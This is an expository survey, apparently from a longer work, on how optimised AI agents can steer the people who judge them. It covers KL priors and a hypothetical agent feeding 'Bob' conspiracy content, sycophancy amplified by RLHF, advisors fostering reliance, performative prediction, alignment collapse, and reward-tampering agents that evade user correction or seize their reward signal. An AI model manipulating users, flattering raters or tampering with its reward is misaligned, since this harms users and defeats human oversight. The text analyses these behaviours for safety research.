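In this example, episodes last ten steps and β is 50. The prior assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the agent showing Bob conspiracy content at every step, and nearly all the remaining probability to it never doing so. If we judge by Bob's current state, U is 800 for constant influence, as before, and 0 for leaving him alone. The formula multiplies the prior odds by exp(800/50), or about 8.9 million, so the odds become about 9 to 1 in favour of influence. The resulting policy has a KL divergence from the prior of about 12 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). The agent incurs about 600 points in penalties to collect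 an average reward of about 720.

If Bob's initial state judges every step instead, constant influence earns −1,000 and its odds fall to about 2 in 10^15. The prior, the penalty and the available actions are the same, so the change of judge alone shifts the odds by a factor of about 4 × 10^15. That is far more than the factor of a million by which the prior disfavours constant influence. A guided image model has both a prior and a frozen classifier to protect it, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about what the prior can do alone.

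The odds depend heavily on the numbers chosen. With the original +10 for inaction, the odds in favour of influence are only about 1.2 to 1, and the agent's behaviour diverges from human behaviour by about 7 nats. Doubling β to 100, with inaction back at 0, cuts the odds to about 3 in 1,000, so a strong enough penalty does protect Bob. But the same penalty would also hold the agent back from any useful act that people rarely perform.

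Making influence rarer in the prior has a limited effect. Each extra step adds 100 points, which multiplies the odds by about 7. If influence were a thousand times rarer, the agent would need only three or four more steps to make up the difference.

That is partly because this prior charges for influence only once. After the agent has shown Bob one piece of conspiracy content, the prior predicts that it will carry on. Suppose instead that the prior treats every step afresh, with probability q of influence each time. The log of the odds for constant influence, against none, is then

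H · [log(q/(1−q)) + 2] − 4

Longer episodes favour influence only if the bracket is positive, which requires q to exceed 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. With +10 for inaction, the threshold is about 0.14. The table gives the odds for influence when Bob's current state judges.

| Steps | One in a million for the whole strategy | 5% at each step | 20% at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 2,500 | 1 to 6,000 | 1 to 2.5 |
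| 10 | 9 to 1 | 1 to 690,000 | 8 to 1 |
| 20 | 4 billion to 1 | 1 to 9 billion | 4,000 to 1 |

The agent could also switch back and forth, but the tipping point for long episodes is still about 0.12 when every possible sequence is counted. The best policy influences Bob at about 5% of steps when q = 0.1, less often than the prior does, and at about 99% of steps when q = 0.2.

Real human behaviour probably lies between the two kinds of prior. People are fairly consistent, and somebody who has spent ten minutes trying to convert you will probably keep trying. A language model that predicts the next message from the conversation so far will reflect this consistency. The table's middle column therefore probably overstates the protection a prior gives in long conversations.

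### Rare acts and everyday ones

If the prior gives a behaviour probability p, making the behaviour certain requires a KL divergence from the prior of at least log(1/p) nats. That is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million act and 1.2 nats for something people do 30% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this means for agreement with a user's false beliefs. Let p be the share of the original model's replies that agree, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over the replies that agree and those that don't. The best policy under a KL penalty changes the share of agreement by

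p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Training increases agreement whenever m₁ is larger than m₀, but the factor p(1 − p) keeps the increase small if the original model almost never agrees. If m₁ is ten times m₀, a model that agreed with 30% of false beliefs will agree with 81% of them after training, and a behaviour that began at one in a million will rise to one in a hundred thousand.

In their experiments, rewards learned from human comparisons favoured agreement over correction on a nontrivial fraction of prompts, and this tilt predicted which way the model's behaviour drifted. They attribute this to a bias in the human ratings, which optimisation amplified. Their judge stays fixed, so the result concerns what a biased judge rewards. It still matters for judges whose standards can change, because flattery is an ordinary way to make someone more trusting, and training makes it more common even before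 anyone's standards have changed.

Rarity doesn't fully protect the judge either. Shapira and colleagues point out that rare replies with extremely high rewards can dominate m₁ and reverse the direction of the shift. Bob's ten steps work similarly, because the reward for changing him accumulates until it outweighs the prior. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes a safety-trained chatbot that occasionally behaved harmfully after further training for users' thumbs-up.

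Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy that subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward. It produces the policy closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, out of all those that are no more sycophantic than the original model. To use it, developers need a way to detect agreement with a false belief, which is feasible for arithmetic mistakes but much harder for a slow shift in someone's politics. The remedy also doesn't remove any flattery the model had already learned from people.

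### Sampling and human limits

The defenders reply that guided systems sample rather than maximise. This is true of Bob's agent, which leaves him alone in one episode out of ten, while an agent that maximised real-time reward over ten steps never would. But that is little reassurance, because Bob's agent doesn't leave him alone in the other nine.

The reply is much stronger for best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws N outputs from the prior and delivers the one that the judge scores highest. However high its score, an act with prior probability p can't be delivered more than N·p of the time. With 16 draws, a one-in-a-million act stays below 1 in 60,000. But if 30% of replies flatter the user, 16 draws will include at least one flattering reply 99.7% of the time, and a judge who likes flattery will nearly always get it. Outside a simulation, a developer also can't draw 16 whole relationships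 with a real person and keep the best, so the system has to choose reply by reply, and small, ordinary acts of influence are common at that level.

Another defence is that the agent will influence people, but in human ways. People have long experience of salesmen, preachers and charming friends, and have learned some resistance to them. A prior that makes inhuman methods of persuasion extremely unlikely keeps the agent to methods that we know how to handle. This argument has considerable merit, because the worst fears about manipulation involve techniques that nobody has tried, and a KL penalty is largest for these.

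A prior over messages makes each message look like something a person would write, but it doesn't necessarily limit how many messages an agent sends or how consistently they push in one direction. This is a weakness because human influence is limited partly by people's time and attention. A salesman, for example, goes home, gets bored, or has other customers.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this kind of accumulation. An advisor can only talk, and a user follows its advice some fraction ε of the time. At each round the advisor either gives the most helpful answer or gives a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more reliant on it. The second choice loses some approval immediately. It pays off later because a reliant user second-guesses the same answer less and rates it higher, so by the test of scoring the same output twice, the advisor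 has changed its judge. (The model covers reliance only, and leaves changes in what the user wants for future work.)

In Oberman's worked example, a reliance-building message immediately lowers approval by 0.1 points. If the user doesn't rely on the advisor yet, it then raises approval by 0.01 in every later round, and the advisor values each round 5% less than the one before. The message needs 15 later rounds to make up for the lost approval. The best advisor therefore never cultivates reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does in sessions of 16. A safety check that limits how far any single message can move the user, given how reliant they already are, would flag neither advisor, because every possible message passes it automatically.

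Oberman's advisor has no behavioural prior. Adding a KL penalty would work roughly like increasing the amount deducted from its reward for each reliance-building message. Doubling that deduction to 0.2 stops the optimal advisor in the example from cultivating reliance in sessions of any length. But if the advisor also discounts future rewards by 1% per round instead of 5%, the incentive returns in sessions of 24 rounds or more. Warm, engaging messages that encourage someone to come back are also common in human conversation, so the KL penalty on them would probably be small.

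Oberman's remedies do not change the prior. Erasing the advisor's influence at short enough intervals removes the incentive to build reliance, and an outside cap on reliance limits how much control the user can lose from then on. These remedies give up some of the benefits of a long relationship and do not reverse what the advisor has already steered the user into doing.

### Priors that only imitate

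The behavioural prior available to developers is a model that predicts what people do, not the accurate description assumed so far. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to such a model can permit behaviour that no human would show.

Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, but the imitator has seen too little of the person to be sure and gives the action a 1% chance. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person. A good imitator should be uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so the agent will find many such actions there.

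Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about human behaviour, with more weight on simpler ones. For any hypothesis about how people act, there is a second one on which people act that way until some unprecedented event and then pursue the agent's reward as effectively as possible. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second hypothesis is only slightly more complicated than the first. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so the imitator must still give the second some weight. The agent can wait for the event and then switch to reward-seeking behaviour, incurring a one-time penalty for the switch and little further penalty for continuing.

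The bound on that cost depends on the length of a few short computer programs, not on how much human data the imitator has seen. As the data grows, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, but their number falls extraordinarily slowly. The theorem holds for any reward that depends on the agent's history, including one the agent can alter. Cohen and colleagues are particularly worried about an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal, although the humans it imitates never would.

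They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student. The agent played the teacher, with the same model as its prior, and earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. Instead of a penalty, each agent had a fixed KL budget for a whole conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats to spend, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a safe half-point every time. The agent spent much of its budget on the first few silences, after which silence was what the prior itself predicted. With 10 nats it managed the same trick less reliably. (Influencing Bob at 12 nats would fall between the two budgets.)

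A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the prior does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would sit in silence while a student says things like "I didn't want to bother you." In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. With the same total budget, silence was no less frequent in longer conversations, and at 20 nats it was more frequent. The team therefore advises developers to monitor the total divergence over an episode rather than the average per token.

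The silent teacher exploited a fixed judge rather than changing it. The experiment also differs greatly from the theorem, as the team concedes: the theorem's imitator is impossible to build, Mixtral was too weak to show the full failure, and silence was simple for reasons mostly unrelated to how well it earned reward. But the experiment does show that a trained agent can push a real language model into a simple, inhuman routine and stay there with little penalty. This undercuts the hope that a human-like prior will keep influence within human limits, at least over long episodes and in situations that the training data doesn't cover.

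Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to the alternatives. Anything with zero probability under the prior keeps zero probability at any finite KL divergence. Total variation distance measures the largest difference in the probability of any event. If a developer limits that instead, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximise reward, even when the prior is a perfect copy of a trusted person.

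Their proposed fix is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The leftover probability goes to asking a human for help. If the true description of the demonstrator is in the set, an agent that stays within a given KL budget of this imitator also stays within that budget of the demonstrator. The chance of asking for help shrinks over time. Nobody knew how to build a practical version when they proposed it, and they were reluctant to recommend the obvious approximation, a group of models, where mistakes could be catastrophic.

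Even a perfect version would only guarantee that the agent stays close to the demonstrators. The agent won't tamper with a reward signal if they never do. But it may copy the way they flatter customers or persuade friends to change their minds, and a judge that rewards the results will make it do so more often than they did.

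## Performative prediction and judges retrained on what they judge

One defence against a faulty judge is to keep the agent close to human behaviour. Another is to keep retraining the judge, although the new ratings come from people who have already dealt with the agent. Performative prediction, a branch of machine-learning theory that grew out of forecasting, covers loops in which a model learns from data that its earlier versions helped to produce.

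### Forecasts that change the outcome

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, when a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, the rate makes default more likely. Some performative predictions defeat themselves, as when a navigation app predicts that a road will be clear and drivers fill it. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), gives an example of one that fulfills itself. A hospital's model predicts that a patient will probably die, so doctors replace life-saving treatment with supportive care. The patient then dies, and the prediction is counted as a success if it is judged against the outcome.

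The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, describe a 1954 reply by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. If the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast, at least one forecast will still come true after it is published. For example, if forecasting a 50% vote share produces 54%, and forecasting 60% produces 58%, some forecast between 50% and 60% must equal the result it produces.

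Perdomo and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning. Let w be the parameters of a predictor, and let z be an example, made up of some features and an outcome. The *distribution map* D(w) gives the distribution of examples that people produce once developers deploy w. If ℓ(z; w) is the predictor's loss (its error) on an example, then its *performative risk* is

PR(w) = E[ℓ(z; w)], with z drawn from D(w).

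The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data used to test them. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if, on the data it produces, no other model would have a lower loss. If developers retrain a stable model on those data, they get the same model.

### The coin that follows its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss has a label X, either +1 or −1. The predictor forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + wX, but the real probability is 1/2 + μX + εwX. Here μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the real probability. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

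Once developers deploy w, the value that best fits the new data is μ + εw, so each round of retraining replaces w with that value. Retraining leaves only the stable point, μ/(1 − ε), unchanged. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, a model that starts at 0 moves to 0.1, then 0.125, then 0.131, and settles at 0.133.

To find the optimum, split the performative risk into the coin's own unpredictability and the square of the forecast's error:

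PR(w) = [1/4 − (μ + εw)²] + (w − μ − εw)² = 1/4 − 2μw + (1 − 2ε)w²

This is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.2. For tosses labelled +1, the table compares the two models and the one that developers would fit before any forecast had an effect.

| Model | w | Forecast of heads | Real chance of heads | Unpredictability | Squared error | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before deployment | 0.1 | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2344 | 0.0006 | 0.2350 |
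| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 | 0 | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.2 | 70% | 65% | 0.2275 | 0.0025 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model's forecast for heads is five percentage points too high. The model still has the lowest risk, because its more extreme forecast makes the coin more biased, and a biased coin is easier to predict.

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right, so it would pass any check against its own data. But the model has also changed the coin, which would land heads 60% of the time if w were 0. A retrained judge can therefore agree perfectly with the latest ratings even though the system it belongs to has changed the raters.

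### When retraining settles down

Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure this with a general version of ε, where changing w by one unit shifts the data by at most ε. They measure the shift by "earth mover's distance", the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Let γ be the minimum curvature of the loss, so that a high γ means the loss rises quickly as w moves away from its best value. Let b be the most that the slope of the loss can change when an example moves by one unit. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εb/γ. If ε < γ/b, this factor is less than one, and retraining converges to a single stable model. In the coin example the factor is ε, so each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance.

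Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. Suppose a road jams whenever the forecast chance of a jam is below one half, and stays clear otherwise. If developers retrain the model on only the latest data, its forecasts will alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove every condition on how people respond. Their result covers any "no-regret" training method, which is one whose average loss ends up close to that of the best single model in hindsight, whatever data arrive. They prove that if developers choose at random among all the models such a method produced, the resulting mixture is approximately stable, and more rounds make it more stable. In a version of the road example, retraining on the whole history instead of the latest round brings the forecasts close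 to one half, which is also the optimum.

This matters because real responses are often abrupt. Wisconsin's schools, for instance, give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so graduation rates jump at that point. Randomising also avoids a computational obstacle. When people respond strongly, finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard, meaning as hard as a family of fixed-point problems that have no known fast general method.

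The new theorem still guarantees only stability. It compares the deployed models with alternative models on the data that the deployed models produced, without accounting for the data that the alternatives would have produced. The no-regret guarantees that Farina and Perdomo use also rely on properties such as convexity (a bowl-shaped loss), which the training loss of a large neural network generally lacks.

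Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable and optimal models lie close together under some conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk. In a simple version of the paper's example, w lies between −1 and 1, the outcome z always equals 0.75w, and the loss is −wz + w²/2. Each round of retraining multiplies w by 0.75, so the model approaches 0, where the performative risk, −0.25w², is highest. In this family of examples, retraining converges to the worst model whenever ε lies between γ/(2b) and γ/b.

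"Worst" here refers to the predictor's own loss. The best models in this example push outcomes as far as they will go, so someone who wanted people left alone might well prefer the stable point.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why developers usually reach stable models rather than optimal ones. Developers can check that a model is stable with data from a single deployment, but to check that it is optimal, they would have to know how people would respond to every other model. Ordinary retraining doesn't search for the optimum, which gives people some protection against being steered, though training on total reward over a long horizon may search for it.

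The basic framework also assumes that people respond to each model as though it were the first one deployed. This doesn't fit Bob, whose response to conspiracy content depends on what he has already seen. Several extensions let responses depend on earlier models, and Farina and Perdomo also apply their result to such cases.

### Learning, steering and power

A predictor can reduce its performative risk either by fitting the world better or by changing the world. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering. If v is the current model and Risk(w, D) is the average loss of w on data from D, then

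PR(w) = Risk(w, D(v)) + [Risk(w, D(w)) − Risk(w, D(v))]

The first term measures how well w fits current conditions, and the bracket measures what w gains or loses by changing them. If a developer replaces the stable coin forecaster with the optimal one, the fit to current data gets worse by 0.0044, but steering lowers the risk by 0.0067, for a net gain of 0.0022. The new model would do worse in an offline test on stored data but better in a live trial. Developers who choose between systems by live trials may therefore select for steering without intending to.

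A firm's potential gain from steering depends on how much it can change people's data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a measure of this called *performative power*, the largest average change that a firm could cause in people's data by any action open to it. Under suitable conditions, the benefit of steering is at most a constant times the firm's performative power, so a firm with none can improve only by learning. In the coin example, suppose the forecaster starts at the stable point and may choose any w from 0 to 0.5. Its performative power is about 0.09, because its most extreme forecast would change the results of about 9% of tosses.

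In an economic model that the survey describes, a monopoly has the most performative power, and personalisation increases that power. Two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have none, since users can leave a firm that tries to steer them. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation isn't interchangeable with a rival that remembers nothing, so competition may protect its users less than it does in the model. Performative power also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so an excellent mathematics tutor would have high performative power.

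### A policy that leads its reward model

Reward models are also predictors. In iterative RLHF, developers train a policy against a reward model, collect ratings of the new policy's outputs, retrain the reward model on those ratings, and repeat. The policy's outputs therefore affect the reward model that judges it in the next round.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat this as a leader-follower game, which economists call a Stackelberg game. The policy moves first, with parameters w. The reward model responds with φ*(w), the parameters that best fit ratings of that policy's outputs. If J is the usual objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, then a policy that took the response into account would maximise

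F(w) = J(w, φ*(w))

By the chain rule, its gradient has two parts:

dF/dw = ∂J/∂w + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dw)

Ordinary training uses only the first part, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second part, a steering term, is the policy's effect on its own reward through the retrained judge.

Gauthier and colleagues turn this second part into a reward for individual outputs. Let ℓ(x; φ) be the reward model's error on output x, and let L be the average error over the policy's outputs plus any regularisation (a penalty on extreme parameters). At the best fit, the gradient of L with respect to φ is zero. If the policy produces x slightly more often, the best fit moves in the direction

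I(x) = −[∇²L]⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x; φ*)

where the derivatives are with respect to φ. Statisticians call this the influence function. The movement changes the scores of all outputs, and its effect on the policy's average reward is g · I(x), where g is the average gradient of the reward over the policy's outputs. Producing x therefore earns its own score plus whatever it does to scores in general:

r̃(x) = r(x) + g · I(x)

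This is the effective reward. Training on it, with the usual KL penalty, follows the full gradient of F.

The steering term has a simple interpretation if the reward model learns by squared error from a true utility U(x), and if you count only the effect that training on x has on x's own score. It then becomes

−(r(x) − U(x)) · ‖∇r(x)‖²

which is negative for overrated outputs and positive for underrated ones. Suppose a reward model gives a summary with an invented figure 9 points when it deserves 3, and gives an honest summary the 7 points it deserves. If the squared gradient is 0.5, the effective rewards are 6 and 7, and the honest summary wins. The correction anticipates what the reward model will learn when a rater checks the figure.

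### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues use the term *alignment collapse* for what can happen when training leaves out the steering term. The policy moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved on to other errors. (They also describe retraining as reinforcing the errors, which is a stronger claim than this account of a chase supports.)

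In their simplest experiment, an output is a list of 50 numbers. True utility peaks at 10 when the first three numbers are all 2 and the other 47 are 0, and it falls as any number moves away from these values. The reward model is linear, so it can't represent a peak. Over 300 rounds, the ordinary policy moved the 47 numbers further from 0, which earned it high scores while true utility fell. A policy with the simplified correction, which Gauthier and colleagues call *foresighted policy optimisation*, ended close to the peak.

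They also prove that collapse can be a lasting equilibrium in an idealised version of this setup. The policy's outputs stay on the line set by the reward model's initial weights and settle beyond the best point on that line. This resembles the stable points that Miller and colleagues warned about, because retraining settles at an inferior point.

The next experiment used ten numbers, and its reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. It ran for 4,000 rounds, and the reward model trained on only the 50 most recent outputs. Averaged over five random seeds, ordinary training again missed the peak, while the corrected policy came close. But enlarging the layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse even without foresight. Keeping the full history of ratings also brought ordinary training near the peak, whereas keeping the last 500 didn't reliably help. Collapse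 in this setting was mostly caused by weak reward models trained on too little history, and developers already know how to fix those problems.

The team then tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model. The reward model was another small network in which only the final layer was trained. A frozen copy of the Llama model stood in for human raters, preferring answers to which it assigned a higher probability. In each of 500 rounds, the policy generated eight short answers to a prompt and was trained on the one with the best score. Afterwards, another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers that the trained policies gave to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

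The corrected policy beat the ordinary one on 440 questions, lost on 256 and tied on 121, a win rate of 63.2% excluding ties. This overstates the value of foresight, because the correction used the stand-in human's judgment of every candidate answer and so had better information about quality. Developers couldn't ask a person about each candidate outside an experiment.

A second version of the correction avoids this by comparing the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered the score for a kind of answer, the method infers that the reward model was overrating it. These estimates had the right sign for about 93% of candidates. This version won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374, for a win rate of 54.6% excluding ties (one-sided p = 0.029). It is the fairer test, but the advantage is small and comes from a single training run. Gauthier and colleagues compared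 the trained policies only with one another, so the results don't show whether ordinary training made the original model less truthful.

The theory assumes that the reward model has a single best fit, with a loss that curves upwards in every direction. This assumption failed at all 81 points the team checked in the neural-network experiment. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the exact one, so the failure may not matter much in practice.

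### Why foresight helps here

These results seem to contradict the rest of the theory. A policy that foresees its effect on the reward model behaves better than one that doesn't, but foresight led Oberman's advisor to cultivate reliance, and it makes the optimal coin forecaster overstate its forecasts.

The explanation is that Gauthier and colleagues hold true utility fixed and let only the estimate of it move. You can check this with a short argument. Suppose the reward model can add a constant to all its scores, and developers fit it by squared error, without regularisation, until the fit can't improve. Its errors on the policy's outputs must then average zero, because otherwise shifting every score would improve the fit. So after retraining,

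E[r(x)] = E[U(x)]

even if the reward model is crude. F(w) is then the average true utility minus the KL penalty, and a policy that looks past the retraining can't gain by fooling the reward model. (Developers who train on comparisons between pairs of outputs don't fix the overall level of the scores, so for them the argument is only a guide.)

Now let the raters' standards depend on the policy. If their evaluating state is θ(w), the same argument gives

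E[r(x)] = E[U(x, θ(w))]

and the policy can raise its reward either by producing better outputs or by producing more generous raters. Retraining no longer removes the gain, because the reward model is right about what the raters now think.

In a simple example with no KL penalty, a policy flatters the rater in a fraction q of its replies. By the raters' original standard, honest replies are worth 6 points and flattering ones 4. If that standard stays fixed, the average reward after retraining is 6 − 2q, so a policy that anticipates retraining never flatters. A policy that doesn't anticipate it may do worse, because it will flatter until the next retraining if the current reward model mistakenly gives flattery 8 points.

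But suppose flattery puts raters in a generous mood that adds 3q points to every reply, raising the average after retraining to 6 + q. The policy with foresight now flatters all the time and earns 7 points for replies that were originally worth 4. For a policy without foresight, honest replies still score two points more than flattering ones at every value of q, so accurate retraining keeps it honest. In performative prediction terms, honesty is stable and constant flattery is optimal. The advantage of foresight has reversed only because the policy can now move the raters' standard.

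Ignoring the future isn't a reliable safeguard either. Suppose instead that flattery makes raters like it more, adding 5q points to flattering replies only. Those replies then score 4 + 5q, which is more than 6 once q exceeds 0.4. A policy that starts by flattering 30% of the time will move towards honesty as developers retrain it, while one that starts at 50% will move towards constant flattery. Both end points are stable, and a temporary error in the reward model could push a policy across the 0.4 threshold.

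The practical version of foresighted optimisation treats any rise in an answer's score between two versions of the reward model as evidence that the earlier version underrated it. This is a weakness because scores also rise when raters' standards change. If an agent's short summaries have made managers impatient with detail, the retrained reward model will give such summaries higher scores. The method will then give them a bonus, so a correction meant to counter exploitation of the judge would reward the agent for changing the judge's standards.

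Gauthier and colleagues' experiments couldn't detect this because they used a frozen model in place of a human. They hint at the problem in their discussion, where they call sycophancy an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model into overrating its outputs. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that a policy with foresight corrects itself. The two claims can both be true if some overrating survives retraining, which might happen with regularisation or a changed rater. Their theory doesn't cover the second case.

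So iterative RLHF with foresight is safest where the ratings can be checked against something the agent can't alter, such as whether a proof is valid, and most dangerous where the raters' current approval is the only standard, as with a companion chatbot.

### Discriminators and real photographs

The website portraits that impressed Grace came from a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network (the generator) draws pictures and another (the discriminator) acts as the judge, learning to tell them from real photographs. Developers train the two together, so the discriminator constantly learns from pictures it has just judged. This is good evidence for part of the guidance analogy, because the judge can keep changing throughout training and the faces can still look realistic.

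The discriminator moves, but real photographs anchor it. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator assigns picture x the following probability of being real:

p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x))

where p_real and p_gen are the picture's probabilities among photographs and among generated images. Suppose a certain odd ear appears in 1% of photographs and 3% of generated pictures. Pictures with that ear, if they are otherwise typical, get a score of 25%, so the generator does better by drawing fewer of them. This is the same self-correction as in Gauthier and colleagues' model, and it works for the same reason. Nothing the generator draws can change what the people in the photographs looked like.

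Generators sometimes fail too, jumping from one narrow type of picture to another as the discriminator learns to detect each one, much as a policy in alignment collapse moves from error to error. But developers can always compare the generator's pictures with the photographs.

This training also has a natural stopping point. Once the generated pictures are distributed exactly like the photographs, the best discriminator scores every picture 50% and does no better than chance. Training on human approval has no such stopping point, since a reply can nearly always be a little more pleasing.

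The anchor fails if generated pictures get into the collection of "real" ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof that generative models retrained partly on their own output still converge if the share of generated data is small enough. By analogy, an agent's judge would need enough ratings from people the agent hasn't influenced.

Developers could get ratings that the agent hasn't influenced from people who have never used it, or from ratings stored before deployment. Stored ratings can't drift, but relying on them locks in old standards, and people's standards also change for good reasons. Fresh raters avoid this problem. If they score the same outputs as the agent's regular users, any difference between the groups helps to show how far the agent has changed its users' standards. That difference needs careful interpretation, since people who choose to use an agent may have had different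 standards to begin with. Fresh raters will also miss what regular users have rightly learned. For example, a newcomer to mathematics may still prefer a loose explanation. Fresh raters also become harder to find as more people use the agent, because even people who have never used it will read text it helped to write and talk to people who rely on it.

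## Causal theory of when an agent has reason to tamper with its reward

Retraining keeps a judge reliable only if some of its data come from a source the agent can't alter, such as photographs or people who have never used the agent. Causal theory offers a more general way to find which parts of a system an agent has reason to alter. Researchers draw a diagram of what affects what, look for paths by which tampering would raise the agent's reward, and redesign the reward to remove those paths. A KL penalty penalizes unusual actions but leaves the paths in place.

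### Causal influence diagrams

In a causal influence diagram, square nodes represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its reward, and circles everything else. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides, and all other arrows show that one thing can directly affect another.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the example of a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks by two routes:

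posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

The designers want the system to find posts that suit the user, not to change the user's opinions so that clicks come more easily. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable X if, under every optimal policy, its expected reward would change if X alone responded to some different action d:

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the total reward, and X_d is the value X would have taken if the agent had done d.

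Suppose a calm user clicks on 40% of neutral posts and 30% of political ones. Political posts make the user angry, and an angry user clicks on 60% of them. The best policy shows political posts and gets a click rate of 60%. If the user saw those posts but kept the opinions that neutral posts would have produced, the rate would be 30%. The two rates differ, so the system has a control incentive over opinions.

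A diagram can rule out such an incentive without any numbers. For diagrams with a single decision, Everitt and colleagues prove that a control incentive over X is possible if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. If such a chain exists, some numbers produce the incentive, but the real ones may not.

The proposed remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the original user would make. This removes the causal arrow from the user's opinions to the reward. In the example, neutral posts now score higher, 40% to 30%. The predictions must leave out the effect of earlier posts, because otherwise the reward would again depend on opinions the recommender has influenced.

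Unlike the influence incentive in Carroll and colleagues' model, a control incentive exists only if the agent gains from changing the user's opinions. This makes it closer to intention, and *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) shows that the same pattern of arrows determines which outcomes an agent could intend. The diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, and their accuracy depends on how well the designer knows which arrows to draw.

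### Three ways to tamper with a reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. Two squares hold its settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and stepping on a square flips that setting between +1 and −1. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects both settings. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both to +1 and push both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

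Let φ_t be the settings of the reward function in use at step t, and let θ be the standard by which the person judges. The agent receives R(s_t; φ_t), while the person wants it to maximise R(s_t; θ). In this model θ never changes. The route to worry about is

action → φ → reward

An agent can tamper with three things:

- **The reward function.** Some versions of a Super Mario game had a bug that let players run arbitrary code by making the right moves. An agent could use it to set its own score.
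- **The feedback that trains it.** In the grid world, the agent can walk around the user to avoid correction.
- **The inputs it reads.** A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. In a second grid world, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens.

The first two kinds of tampering change the judge. The third gives the judge false information without changing its rule, so it is closer to exploiting a judge. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues thought most agents weren't yet capable of serious tampering, though language models have since tampered with their rewards in tests.

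### Judging the future by the present reward function

In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one remedy, in which the agent scores possible futures with its current reward function. At step k it maximises the sum of R(s_t; φ_k) over later steps t, instead of the sum of R(s_t; φ_t). This removes the causal arrow from later settings to reward, so the agent gains nothing directly by changing those settings to give higher rewards.

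But another route remains, because the agent's later actions will follow its later settings:

action → later φ → later actions → world → reward by present φ

An agent that plans for this has reason to protect its present settings, so the remedy stops one kind of tampering but encourages another. In the grid world, the agent avoids both the user and the two squares and keeps collecting rocks.

A second version also removes this route, by planning as if the present settings will control all later actions. This agent has no reason to resist or seek correction. In the grid world, its direct path passes the user, who corrects the settings, and it then gathers diamonds. Its behaviour can be inconsistent, since it may push rocks into the goal area and later have to clear them out.

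Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Letting the user change it seems more important for a learned judge, which will certainly contain mistakes.

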